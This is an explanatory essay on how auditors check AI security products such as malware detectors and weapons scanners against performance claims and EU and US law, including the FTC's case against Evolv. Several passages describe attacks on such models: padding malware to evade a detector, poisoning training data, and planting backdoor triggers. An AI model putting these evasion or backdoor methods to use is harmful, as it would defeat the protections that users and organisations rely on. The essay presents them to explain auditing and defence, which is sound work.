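# Verifying that an AI security system complies with the rules and works as intended

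## What it means for an AI security system to work as intended

An AI security system is an AI system whose task is to protect something. Malware detectors determine which files a computer may run, intrusion detectors identify hostile traffic on a network, and weapons scanners determine which visitors a guard should stop. Most of these products use machine learning, in which a training procedure derives the rules for telling good from bad from a large collection of labelled examples, rather than engineers writing them. The provider is the company that makes the system and answers to the regulator for it. An auditor is anyone who checks the system against a rule or a claim, whether a public authority or an independent firm. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) adopts a definition of an audit as a systematic evaluation of the claims, expectations or standards that pertain to an AI system,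 and adds that an audit only produces information, which somebody else has to act on.

### A file, a score and a threshold

Malware detection is a convenient example because researchers publish both data and models. For *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) collected 3.2 million files over 64 weeks and trained a detector on those from the first 52 weeks. Software first converts each file, without running it, into 2,568 numbers that record such things as its size, how often each byte value occurs, the entries in its header and the details of its digital signature. The model uses those numbers to compute a score between 0 and 1, and a threshold determines what the product does with the file. If the threshold is 0.8, for example, the product blocks a file that scores 0.93 and allows one that scores 0.41.

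Such a product can block a harmless file, which is a false alarm, or allow a malicious one, which is a miss. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses, so neither figure means much without the other. At a threshold that gave false alarms on 1% of harmless files, Joyce and colleagues' detector caught 94.48% of the malware from the last 12 weeks. That test contained 303,000 files of each kind, so the detector produced about 3,000 false alarms and 16,700 misses.

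Malware makes up far less than half of real traffic, however. If one file in a thousand is malicious, then in a million files the same detector would catch about 945 of the 1,000 malicious ones and raise nearly 10,000 false alarms, so roughly eleven in twelve alarms would be wrong. Joyce and colleagues note that many malware detection tasks need a false alarm rate below 0.1%.

An auditor cannot replace the counting by inspecting the model to find out why it blocked a file. This particular model consists of 500 small decision trees, each with up to 64 end points, and its score is the sum of one number from each tree. Anyone who has the model can retrace that sum for a given file, but they will find only 500 small contributions, each based on a few comparisons (is this header field larger than that value?), and no reason such as "this program encrypts documents and demands a ransom". Neural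 networks are even harder to explain. They can have billions of weights, the numbers that are set during training and determine how the model responds. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the closing report of a US intelligence research programme on tampered models, calls such networks "essentially black boxes". Some techniques rank which inputs moved a score most, but a ranking does not establish that those inputs were good grounds for the decision.

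### Whose intention

"Works as intended" can mean that the system works as specified, as advertised or as the law requires, and a product can meet one of these standards and fail another. Suppose the provider's engineering specification requires detecting 94% of malware with a 1% false alarm rate, which the detector above does. Suppose the provider also advertises that it stops malware that other antivirus products miss. Joyce and colleagues collected 6,315 malicious files that can be used to test this claim, because none of about 70 antivirus products detected them at first. Their model's area under the precision-recall curve, a summary measure of detection on which a perfect detector scores 1, fell from 0.9971 on the ordinary test to 0.5722 on these files.

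Part of that drop is an artefact, since malware made up only 2% of the harder test and the measure falls when malware is rare. But this cannot explain most of the drop, because the model scored 0.8992 in another test where malicious files were even rarer and came from malware families absent from the training data. The evasive files are harder to detect, so the brochure would be wrong even though the product meets its specification.

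European law partly merges these readings. Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use that the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as set out in the instructions, the promotional or sales material and the technical documentation. It defines performance as the system's ability to achieve that purpose. An auditor can therefore measure a system within the Act's scope partly against claims in its sales material. The law can also impose duties that neither the specification nor the sales material mentions, such as resistance to manipulation.

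### Ordinary performance, resistance to attack, and the single decision

People who ask whether a security system works often confuse three questions: whether it meets the rule in ordinary use, whether it keeps working when someone attacks it, and whether a particular decision was free of interference.

Ordinary performance is the easiest to establish, by running the system on representative cases and counting its errors. A small or badly chosen sample makes the result less reliable, as do doubtful labels. Joyce and colleagues labeled a file harmless if no antivirus product flagged it on a rescan at least 30 days after it first appeared, and malicious if at least five unrelated products did. Malware that every product missed would therefore be labeled harmless, and a detector that caught it would be scored as raising a false alarm.

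Resistance to attack concerns inputs that a representative sample does not contain. An adversarial attack deliberately targets the inputs, the training data or the model to make the system decide wrongly. For example, an attacker could take the malicious file that scored 0.93 and append a long stretch of text from a popular harmless program where the computer never executes it. The malware would work exactly as before, but its size, byte counts and strings would change, and its score would drop to 0.41. The product would then allow the file, even though the 94.48% figure would still be accurate.

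The results are similar for EMBER 2018, an older detector in the same series. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) used it with a threshold meant to keep false alarms below 0.1%, a strict standard for ordinary use, but still describes it as significantly easier to evade than modern classifiers and commercial antivirus products. None of the tools tested there for disguising malware could beat the more advanced classifiers within reasonable limits on time and file size. A good score in ordinary use is therefore poor evidence, either way, of how well a detector withstands attack.

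A system that survives one round of attacks may still fail against another. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how one team bypassed 10 methods for detecting manipulated inputs and another bypassed 13 defences by tailoring its attacks to each one. According to the taxonomy, most protections are empirical, meaning that developers adopt them because they appear to work. The exception is a robustness certificate, a mathematical guarantee that changing an input by less than a stated amount cannot alter the decision. The guarantee covers only changes of that size and kind.

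A detector that does well on both error rate and resistance to attack can still allow a malicious file, and neither measure shows whether someone interfered. The detector missed about 16,700 malicious files in the ordinary test, and those misses can be explained without anyone having targeted it. A new miss may be another ordinary error, or someone may have edited the file until it passed. The error rate describes a population of files, so it cannot distinguish between these causes in a single case. Resistance to attack means that attackers seldom succeed, which does not rule out a successful attack in this case.

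When a network consistently misjudges one category of input, it can be difficult to determine whether someone tampered with it or it was just badly trained, Reese and colleagues observe. According to Vassilev and colleagues, detecting manipulated inputs is as difficult as building a defence against them. Whether an input counts as an attack also depends on the person's purpose, which may not be visible in the input. In *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, Musser, Lohn and colleagues (2023) give the example of a person who wears sunglasses in front of a face recognition camera. The person may be attacking the system or just shielding their eyes from the sun, and it is impossible to tell which from the image alone.

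### How attackers make a model decide wrongly

Most of the vocabulary here comes from NIST's taxonomy, whose current edition was published in March 2025 (Vassilev and colleagues). The taxonomy classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen, the attacker's goal, and what the attacker controls and knows. The goal that matters most for security products is what it calls an integrity violation, in which the attacker forces a system to perform badly against its intended objectives and produce the outputs the attacker wants.

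In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the input to a trained model, without changing the model, so that the model misclassifies it, as with the padded malware above. Unlike an altered photograph, an altered file must still run and altered traffic must still do its work, and techniques from image research often make changes that prevent this. Real attackers tend to use simpler methods. Among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 that attackers had manipulated by cropping, masking and blurring rather than by mathematical optimisation.

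Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker alters the training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants. This is plausible for malware detectors, which learn partly from files that strangers submit. In one incident that Vassilev and colleagues cite, similar but not identical samples of a ransomware family reached the scanning service VirusTotal through a popular sharing platform and caused it to misclassify that family. A model's ordinary error rates will usually reveal poisoning that degrades its overall performance, but not poisoning aimed at a handful of files.

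A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behaviour in a model that appears only when the input contains a trigger. An attacker could plant one in the file scorer by uploading thousands of harmless programs that all contain the same odd string. If the model learns to treat the string as a sign that a file is harmless, the attacker can later put it into malware. Reese and colleagues describe an equivalent attack on an intrusion detector, in which the attacker poisons the training data and then sends attack traffic that carries the trigger. The trigger has to be rare in normal operation, or users would notice. Because it is rare, a test of ordinary performance will almost never set it off, however many files the test includes.

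The fourth term, "natural vulnerability", has no entry in NIST's glossary. It means a weakness that a model learned by accident and that an attacker can exploit like a planted one. The standard example is a model that has seen cows only on grass and treats the grass as part of the cow. Reese and colleagues avoid calling such cases "natural trojans" because "trojan" implies an intent to manipulate. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found these weaknesses widely in models that nobody had tampered with, and judged them as dangerous as injected backdoors. It also found that defences designed to detect injected backdoors were largely ineffective against the natural ones.

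An auditor who finds a trigger that reliably fools a model has proved that the model has a weakness, but not yet that anyone sabotaged it. Vassilev and colleagues similarly report a theoretical result that, without some assumption about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. The difference may not matter to a customer who only wants the weakness fixed, but it would matter to a prosecutor or to a provider trying to establish whether its supplier betrayed it.

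### What the auditor can see, and of which model

An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs to a system and see its outputs, while one with white-box access can also inspect the weights and code. The same terms describe attackers, but NIST's white-box attacker also knows the training data. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that an auditor with white-box access typically does not get that data. They argue that auditors should have at least black-box access, because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system under audit. Casper, Bucknall, Chan and colleagues (2024) call for more than black-box access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. White-box access allows stronger attacks and a closer interpretation of the model, and what they call outside-the-box access, to documentation, data and the provider's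 internal evaluations, helps the auditor decide what to test.

How much access an auditor needs depends on what is being tested. Counting false alarms and misses requires only black-box access. Testing resistance to attack is easier with the model's weights. If the model is a neural network, an auditor who has them can calculate which change to an input will lower its score fastest, while a black-box tester has to search for one by sending queries. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. If a product runs on customers' own computers, any attacker willing to buy a copy and take it apart can also get at the model, so an auditor restricted to black-box access may know less about the system than the attackers it is supposed to stop.

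A test result describes one exact model, whatever access the tester had. Musser and colleagues note that repairing a weakness may require retraining, and test results for the old model do not automatically carry over to the new one. For example, *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* took its threshold from figures for the 2017 version of EMBER but used the 2018 model in its experiments, and it acknowledges that the expected false alarm rate may not hold.

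A hash deals with part of this problem. It is a short fingerprint derived from a file by a standard calculation, and it changes if even one bit of the file changes. An auditor can record the hash of the model under test and later compare it with the hash of the model on a customer's machine. If they match, the two copies are for practical purposes certain to be identical. But if the model already contained a backdoor when the auditor took the hash, the customer's copy contains it too. A threshold stored in a separate settings file can also change without affecting the model's hash, and a matching file on the disk does not prove that the system used that file to produce a given decision.

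An auditor can draw on five kinds of evidence, and most audits combine several:

- Documents, such as design records, instructions and the provider's own test reports, set out what the provider meant to build and which weaknesses it knew of, provided that it wrote them honestly.
- Tests measure how the system behaves on chosen inputs, ordinary or hostile, and support conclusions about other inputs only so far as the chosen ones resemble them.
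- Inspection of the model means searching its weights and code for signs of tampering or weakness, which can turn up faults that no test input would have triggered.
- Cryptographic proof, from a plain hash to a signed statement by secure hardware about which model it ran, can tie a result to one exact model, good or bad.
- Logs record what the system received and decided at the time, and an inquiry into a single decision depends heavily on whether somebody kept them.

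## EU law: what a provider must show, and which security products are covered

Few providers will hand over training data or unflattering test reports unless a customer or a law requires it. *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* (Comiter, 2019) set out an early American plan for such a requirement, proposing "AI Security Compliance" programmes modelled on the PCI rules for protecting card payments.

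An organisation would run a "suitability test" before building anything. It would ask what value the AI system adds, how easily someone could attack it, what damage an attack would do, what the organisation would lose without the system, whether an alternative without AI exists, and who could have manipulated the training data. While building the system, it would guard datasets and models as carefully as passwords and watch for people preparing an attack, such as a user who sends the same image to a content filter a hundred times. It would also need a response plan and a map showing which of its other systems share a dataset that an attacker has compromised.

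Comiter wanted to make all this compulsory for government bodies and the companies that sell AI to them, with waivers where a successful attack would have no effect. Other companies would have to comply only for high-risk uses, such as content filters and self-driving cars. Existing agencies would enforce this. The Department of Justice, for example, could make compliance a condition of its grants to police forces.

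Companies would be judged on whether they had made a reasonable effort. Comiter believed that the weaknesses were inherent in the algorithms and that no company could protect itself completely, so a company that had run the suitability test in good faith might face milder consequences after an attack. An auditor could verify most of this from documents and interviews, but would learn little about how well a given detector withstands evasion. Comiter also saw a conflict with other kinds of audit, because publishing data and models lets outsiders check a system for fairness but also helps attackers. One suggested remedy was to restrict audits to a trusted third party.

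### What Article 15 requires

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) regulates AI systems mainly by what people use them for. Its heaviest duties concern two groups of "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring. Annex I lists other EU laws on products such as medical devices and lifts, and an AI system that serves as a safety component of such a product can also be high-risk.

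Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. The provider must state the system's accuracy, and the metric used to measure it, in the instructions for use. If the malware detector described earlier were high-risk, its instructions would have to include figures such as its detection and false alarm rates.

Robustness in this Article concerns errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Deliberate attacks come under cybersecurity: the system must resist outsiders who exploit its vulnerabilities to alter its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to:

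- data poisoning;
- model poisoning, which here means tampering with pre-trained components that the provider builds on;
- adversarial examples, the inputs used for evasion;
- confidentiality attacks, which extract secrets such as training data from a model;
- model flaws.

The last item has no further definition. On a plain reading it includes natural vulnerabilities, so a provider could not excuse a weakness by saying that nobody planted it.

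Article 15 sets no numerical thresholds and leaves measurement to benchmarks that the European Commission is to encourage. A provider therefore cannot learn from it whether a detector that one attack in twenty can evade is good enough. Article 8 helps a little, since it ties compliance to the system's intended purpose and to the generally acknowledged state of the art. But the state of the art in resisting attacks is poor, so a provider could plausibly comply with a detector that a determined attacker will beat. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also finds legal shortcomings in the provisions on both subjects.

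### The technical file and the people who may read it

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must compile technical documentation that demonstrates compliance. Annex IV of the Act lists the contents, which include the system's design, the origin and labelling of its training data, the cybersecurity measures, the metrics for accuracy and robustness, and test reports signed and dated by the people responsible. Smaller companies may use a simplified form. The Act separately requires the system to keep logs.

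A conformity assessment is the procedure by which a provider establishes, before sale, that its product meets the legal requirements. Article 43 determines who carries it out:

- For most uses in Annex III, including critical infrastructure, the provider assesses itself. It checks its own quality management and technical file, then signs a declaration.
- For biometric systems, the provider may assess itself only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or, where available, common specifications that the Commission has adopted in their place. Otherwise it must go to a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has approved for the task. If the police are to use the system, a public authority takes the notified body's place.
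- For AI in products under Annex I, the provider follows the procedure in the product's own law, which may or may not involve an outside body.

Under Annex VII, a notified body that examines a biometric system gets the training and test data and can run its own tests if the provider's tests do not satisfy it. After exhausting other reasonable means, it can also demand the trained model with its parameters, which amounts to white-box access. If the provider assesses itself instead, no notified body examines the system before sale.

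Public authorities can investigate later. Article 74 gives market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that police products on sale, access to a high-risk system's documentation and its training, validation and test data, as far as their task requires. They can obtain the source code only on a reasoned request, when they need it to assess conformity and audits based on the data and documents have been exhausted or proved insufficient. The authorities must follow confidentiality rules, so the Act deals with the conflict Comiter described much as Comiter suggested.

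Article 74 mentions only source code, but a machine-learning product's behaviour depends on its weights, and its source code may be a few hundred ordinary lines. An authority could argue that its general powers over products extend to the weights. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that amended the Act in July, makes that argument unnecessary for some systems. It puts the Commission's AI Office in charge of many systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and lets the Office order access to the system itself, with explanations.

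### Four security products

All these duties and powers apply only to high-risk systems, and many security products are not high-risk, mainly because of two of the Act's recitals, the numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law that explain its purpose. Recital 54 excludes biometric systems intended solely for cybersecurity and the protection of personal data from the high-risk category. Recital 55 excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity from the "safety components" of critical infrastructure. Recitals guide interpretation, but under EU Court of Justice case law they cannot override an article.

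An intrusion detector at a power grid might read traffic between the control room and the substations and alert staff to anything hostile. Annex III covers safety components in the supply of electricity, but Recital 55 indicates that the detector is not one. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the European Commission's draft guidelines also put cybersecurity components outside the critical infrastructure category. The results can look odd, because the Commission gives an AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre as an example of a high-risk system, while an intrusion detector guarding the same centre would be exempt.

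There is, however, a reasonable argument that some AI security systems are safety components. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* explains that a system can be a safety component because of its purpose or because its failure would endanger health, safety or property. A detector that misses an intruder who then cuts the power to a hospital might qualify on the second ground. The Omnibus restated that ground in a new Article 6(1b). It also listed functions that do not make a system a safety component. The list includes user assistance, automation and quality control, but not cybersecurity.

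The exclusion is still the better reading. The legislature wrote Recital 55 to accompany a definition that already contained the second route, so it evidently saw no contradiction. The recital also describes safety components as systems that directly protect people or the physical infrastructure, whereas an intrusion detector protects the network and only indirectly the transformers. But the exclusion covers only products intended "solely" for cybersecurity, so if the same product can disconnect a substation on its own when it detects an attack, the provider should expect an authority to question whether it still qualifies. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the Court can interpret the Act authoritatively. Even if the detector were high-risk, its provider would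 assess it without a notified body under Article 43.

The high-risk duties do not apply to antivirus software, because no entry in Annex III covers malware detection on ordinary computers. The European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* explains that AI is high-risk under Annex I only if it is a product covered by one of the laws listed there, or a safety component of such a product, and that law requires a third-party assessment. Annex I does not list the EU's law on the cybersecurity of software.

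The new Article 6(1c) makes it hard to treat even security software built into wireless devices as high-risk, because a third-party assessment no longer counts towards that classification if the law requires it solely for risks other than those to health and safety. Annex I includes the law on radio equipment, and Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* reports that the Commission had treated AI cybersecurity components in such devices as high-risk.

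A bank's fraud detector, which scores card payments and holds the suspicious ones, is not high-risk either. The Annex III entry on AI that judges people's creditworthiness makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. This exception is in the Act's binding text, so the provider can rely on it more confidently than the maker of the intrusion detector can rely on a recital. But if a public agency uses AI to decide whose welfare benefits to stop, a different Annex III entry applies, even if the agency calls the system a fraud detector.

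**Live face recognition.** A system that scans a station concourse for people on a watch list is high-risk, if it is legal at all. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 3 High-Risk AI Systems Referred to in Article 6(2)* reproduces the entry, which covers remote biometric identification but not systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, so a face scan that only unlocks a server for an administrator is not covered. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists police use of live identification in public places among the prohibited practices, though the Act allows it in narrow cases, such as a search for a kidnapping victim.

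"Remote" means without the person's active involvement. The European Commission's *Biometrics* guidance, also a draft, gives the example of a football stadium. Cameras in the walls are high-risk if security staff later compare the footage with a database of faces. A camera at the entrance that looks for banned fans is not high-risk, because visitors have to step in front of it to get in. Both systems could run the same model and make the same mistakes, so an auditor has to know where the camera is placed before deciding which rules apply.

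Article 15 therefore does not require the provider of an ordinary antivirus product to guard against poisoning or evasion, although such products routinely face both. An authority also cannot use Article 74 to obtain the product's training data.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) fills part of the gap. It applies to hardware and software that connects to a device or network, whether or not it uses AI. The manufacturer must assess the product's cybersecurity risks and design it to address them. It must ship the product without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings, protect its programs and data from manipulation, limit the parts open to attack, and record relevant security events. After the sale, the manufacturer must test the product regularly and supply security updates.

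The Cyber Resilience Act treats security software as "important" and divides such products into two classes. Software that finds, removes or quarantines malware is in Class I. Its manufacturer may assess the product itself if it has applied harmonised standards, common specifications or a suitable European certification scheme that covers the requirements. Otherwise, an outside body must examine the product or audit the manufacturer's quality system. Firewalls and intrusion detection and prevention systems are in Class II, and always need either an assessment by an outside body or, where a scheme exists, a European cybersecurity certificate. The intrusion detector at the power grid therefore faces a stricter check than it would as a high-risk system under the AI Act.

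But the check covers the security of the product itself. An antivirus program with an encrypted update channel, no known bugs and sensible default settings could pass while missing a third of all malware, because the Act does not set a minimum detection rate or require the manufacturer to publish the product's actual rate.

It is less clear how far the Cyber Resilience Act covers attacks on the model. The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, which seems broad enough to include a detector's failure to catch malware padded with harmless text. If so, a manufacturer that knows of this weakness must fix it before selling the product. Read literally, this rule might keep every detector off the market, because researchers can evade all of them to some extent and the Act sets no evasion rate above which a detector counts as vulnerable. Under Recital 77 of the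 AI Act, manufacturers should consider data poisoning and adversarial attacks when they assess cybersecurity risks, but the recital addresses products that are also high-risk AI systems. The maker of an antivirus product has only the general duty to assess risks.

Under the Act's last article, the rules on approving assessment bodies have applied since 11 June 2026 and the reporting duties since 11 September 2026, while the design requirements and conformity assessments apply from 11 December 2027. A manufacturer that learns that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product must warn the national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency within 24 hours. It must send a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. These reporting duties also cover older products. From 11 December 2027, an authority that gives its reasons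 can also ask for the data and internal documents it needs to assess how the manufacturer designed the product.

If a product falls under both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act can also count as compliance with the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, but not with the accuracy and robustness requirements. The Omnibus added this rule to the AI Act. The manufacturer's declaration must show that the product reaches the level of protection Article 15 requires. An auditor should therefore look for evidence about poisoning and evasion in particular, because evidence of encryption and patching alone would not be enough.

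### Later dates and missing standards

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2027 for products under Annex I. The Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Until the relevant date, no authority can enforce Article 15 against anyone, including the provider of the face recognition system.

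The main official reason for the delay was a shortage of standards. EU product laws state requirements in general terms and leave the technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, a product that meets the standard has a presumption of conformity. Authorities must then treat it as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise.

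By October 2026 only one harmonised standard for the AI Act, on quality management, had been published. It covers how a company organises its design, testing and record-keeping, which is the subject of Article 17. A company that follows it fully is still not presumed to meet the Act's requirements on accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity.

Because the standards are missing, auditors have no agreed test. A standard for face recognition might specify a set of attacks, the number of queries an attacker may make, and the highest acceptable success rate. An auditor could then run that test and compare the result with the limit. Without a standard, the provider chooses the attacks and the limit and justifies both in its technical file. The auditor has to judge whether those choices were reasonable before relying on the result, and a second auditor may disagree, so a fail is as open to dispute as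 a pass. Providers of biometric systems also cannot assess themselves without the standards, so all of them would need notified bodies, which would have no agreed test either.

The Omnibus attributes the delay to late standards and guidance and the slow establishment of national authorities, and argues that keeping the 2026 date would have raised costs without justification. A provider might have paid for an assessment on its own criteria and then paid again when the standards arrived. The *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) from FPF, a privacy think tank, still lists several sets of Commission guidance as pending, including those on risk management and on monitoring products after sale.

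Critics object to the delay for opposite reasons. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and the amendments "more cosmetic than real", since companies will face much the same demands sixteen months later. Supporters of stricter protection can object that people will pass under face recognition cameras during those months without the safeguards the legislature judged necessary. This objection has some force, but an audit in August 2026 would have measured systems against criteria their own providers had chosen. A harder problem is that the new dates are fixed, so the duties will start even if the standards are late again.

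The delay also enlarges an exemption for older systems. The duties apply to a system sold before the deadline only if its design later changes significantly. According to the Omnibus, one unit lawfully on the market before the date is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. A company that sells its first face recognition system in November 2027 could keep selling that design to private customers for years without a conformity assessment. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A significant change of design is harder to identify in machine learning than in machinery. If the company only retrains the model on new faces, the weights and error rates change but the design on paper stays the same, and the amendment does not settle whether that counts.

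## Evolv: a regulator challenges the claims for an AI weapons scanner

A regulator can act against an AI security product without a law specific to AI. In November 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Evolv Technologies, a Massachusetts company that makes walk-through weapons scanners. It sued under Section 5 of the FTC Act, a general ban on deceptive business practices. According to the FTC, school systems made up half of Evolv's business, and over 800 schools in 40 states had its scanners.

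The scanner, Evolv Express, uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to sense the size, shape and material of hidden objects (Ferguson, 2024, *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). If the system classifies an object as a weapon, it raises an alarm and a guard can stop the person. Customers can choose between sensitivity settings, which serve the same purpose as the threshold in the malware detector.

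### What Evolv promised and what the FTC alleged

The BBC reports that in 2021 Peter George, then Evolv's chief executive, said the company had signatures for all guns, all bombs and all large tactical knives. The FTC alleged that Evolv also advertised that Express could ignore harmless belongings, was more accurate than metal detectors and could cut labour costs by 70%. DataGuidance, a legal information service, adds the claim that Express screened visitors ten times faster. Evolv had softened some of its wording before the lawsuit. According to the consumer group Truth in Advertising, it changed "weapons-free zones" in September 2022 to "safe zones" two months later and "safer zones" in November 2023.

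The FTC's main example came from a school in New York State. In October 2022 a student carried a seven-inch knife past an Express scanner and stabbed another student with it. School officials then raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate doubled to 50%, according to Gizmodo's report on the court filing. If that rate is a share of the people scanned, a school of 1,000 students would have 500 false alarms each morning, up from 250. In other cases the scanners missed an off-duty police officer's weapon and raised an alarm over a student's lunchbox.

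These incidents illustrate the trade-off between misses and false alarms. In Ferguson's summary, the allegation is that the scanner did not reliably detect guns and knives at average settings, and that settings that detected them better produced false alarm rates of up to 50%. Evolv had advertised both few misses and few false alarms. A brochure can mislead in this way even if all its figures are accurate, by giving the detection rate from a high-sensitivity setting and the false alarm rate from a low-sensitivity one.

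False alarms also use up the promised savings, because staff have to deal with each one. The FTC alleged that when Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting in 2023 to catch more knives, it warned customers that the setting might require extra staff and would still miss some knives. Evolv also advised schools to add conveyor belts so that staff could divert harmless items by hand, much as they would with an ordinary metal detector. KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools* reports that one Utah school district said it paid $280,000 for a four-year lease and another $250,000 a year for the guards who ran the scanners.

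TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reports that a school switched off another company's detector because it kept mistaking everyday items for guns. Switching off a detector stops the false alarms, but it also means the detector will miss every weapon.

A second charge concerned a test report by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security, which Evolv had promoted as the work of a "fully independent third party". According to Ferguson, the FTC alleged that Evolv had helped design the experiment, worked with the center to remove unfavourable findings from the report, and sponsored lunches at the center's conferences. A buyer could not have learned any of this from reading the report.

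### Asking for the evidence instead of the model

Under the FTC's substantiation doctrine, an advertiser needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. The FTC can therefore challenge a claim by showing either that it is false or that the advertiser lacked adequate evidence when making it.

Neither requires access to the model. One missed knife is enough to refute "detects all weapons." "More accurate than a metal detector" is harder to refute from incidents, but the FTC can ask the seller for its comparison tests. If the seller never ran any, the claim is unlawful even if the scanner is better. The company that knows the product best and profits from the claim therefore has to do the testing. The FTC can also act without a technical standard for weapons scanners, whereas the EU's high-risk rules were delayed because such standards weren't ready.

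The FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) contains the order that settled the case, which a magistrate judge signed on 5 December 2024. It permanently bars Evolv from making ten kinds of claim unless they are not misleading and the company already has "Competent and Reliable Evidence" for them. The list covers:

- detecting weapons and ignoring harmless items;
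- accuracy, false alarms, speed and labour costs, including in comparison with metal detectors;
- testing and its results;
- any other material aspect of performance, including the use of AI.

The evidence must come from tests, studies or other work based on professional expertise. Qualified people must have done this work and evaluated it objectively, using methods their profession generally accepts as accurate and reliable. Evolv may still make any of the listed claims if it has this evidence, although the digital rights group EFF presents the list as an outright ban and asks what Evolv has left to sell.

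Evolv must also keep a copy of each advertisement and customer complaints. The complaints could be useful to an auditor, because a school that finds a knife the scanner missed may well write to the company. The FTC may also demand documents, interview willing employees and pose as a customer.

These provisions govern what Evolv may claim about the scanner. The order sets no minimum detection rate and does not require Evolv to measure or publish one. Evolv could comply by promising "safer zones" instead of, say, detection of 95% of handguns, which would leave a tester very little to measure. Evolv also does not have to share its evidence unless the FTC asks for it, so a school cannot rely on the order to find out how often Express misses a knife.

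### The settlement and its aftermath

Evolv (2024) disagreed with the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. It said that the case concerned past marketing language and that the FTC had not challenged the "fundamental effectiveness" of its technology. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the allegation that Express failed to detect guns and knives reliably at average settings. But Evolv is right that the settlement contains no finding against the scanner. No court tested the allegations, so the case did not establish whether Express works.

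All five commissioners voted for the action, but they disagreed about one remedy. The order gave some schools 60 days to cancel their contracts without owing anything more. Holyoak (2024), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, supported the complaint but argued that the FTC had no power to rewrite contracts under the provision it had used, which allows only injunctions. She cited a unanimous 2021 Supreme Court decision that barred the FTC from recovering money under the same provision. Ferguson thought the remedy was at "the very edge" of the FTC's authority but within it, because it only stopped Evolv from collecting future payments under contracts it had won by misrepresentation. Under either view, the schools could not recover what they had already paid, so a seller can keep years of payments won by an unsupported claim if the regulator is slow to act.

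The right to cancel covered 65 customers with 237 scanners, about 4% of those in use. It excluded schools that had run a pilot of at least 30 days before buying, bought 15 or more scanners, or added more after trying the first ones. Evolv (2025) reported in March 2025 that 60 of the 65 had kept their contracts and that four of the 65 had bought more scanners. This is some evidence that schools could tolerate the false alarms, which they see every morning. It is weak evidence about how often the scanners miss weapons, because a school usually learns of a miss only if somebody finds or uses the weapon.

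The company has grown since. Evolv (2026) reported revenue of $43.8 million for the second quarter of 2026, a third more than a year earlier, and 70 new customers. SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv eXpedite Receives DHS SAFETY Act Designation Alongside Evolv Express* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security designated the company's AI bag scanner a qualified anti-terrorism technology, a status Express already had. The designation limits a seller's liability after a terrorist attack.

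Shareholders have done better than the schools. Evolv agreed in April to pay $15 million to investors who said it had misled them about its main product, its testing and its accounting (Bloomberg Law, *Security Tech Firm Evolv Settles Investor Claims for $15 Million*, 2026). The regulator's order required Evolv to file a sworn compliance report after one year, and its record-keeping duties run until December 2034.

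### Twelve knives and no guns

New York City had meanwhile tried the scanners in its subway. City Limits reports that the trial began at Fulton Street station on 27 July 2024 and moved between stations for 30 days. The police released the results two months after the trial ended, following repeated requests from City & State (2024): 2,749 scans at 20 stations, 118 false alarms and 12 knives. CBS News gives the same counts and adds that the police recovered no guns.

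The trial measured false alarms fairly well. The 118 false alarms were 4.29% of nearly 2,750 scans, with a margin of error of less than one percentage point either way. If each knife set off one alarm, about one alarm in eleven was correct. These figures apply only to subway riders at whatever setting the police used, and results could be much worse in a school full of laptops.

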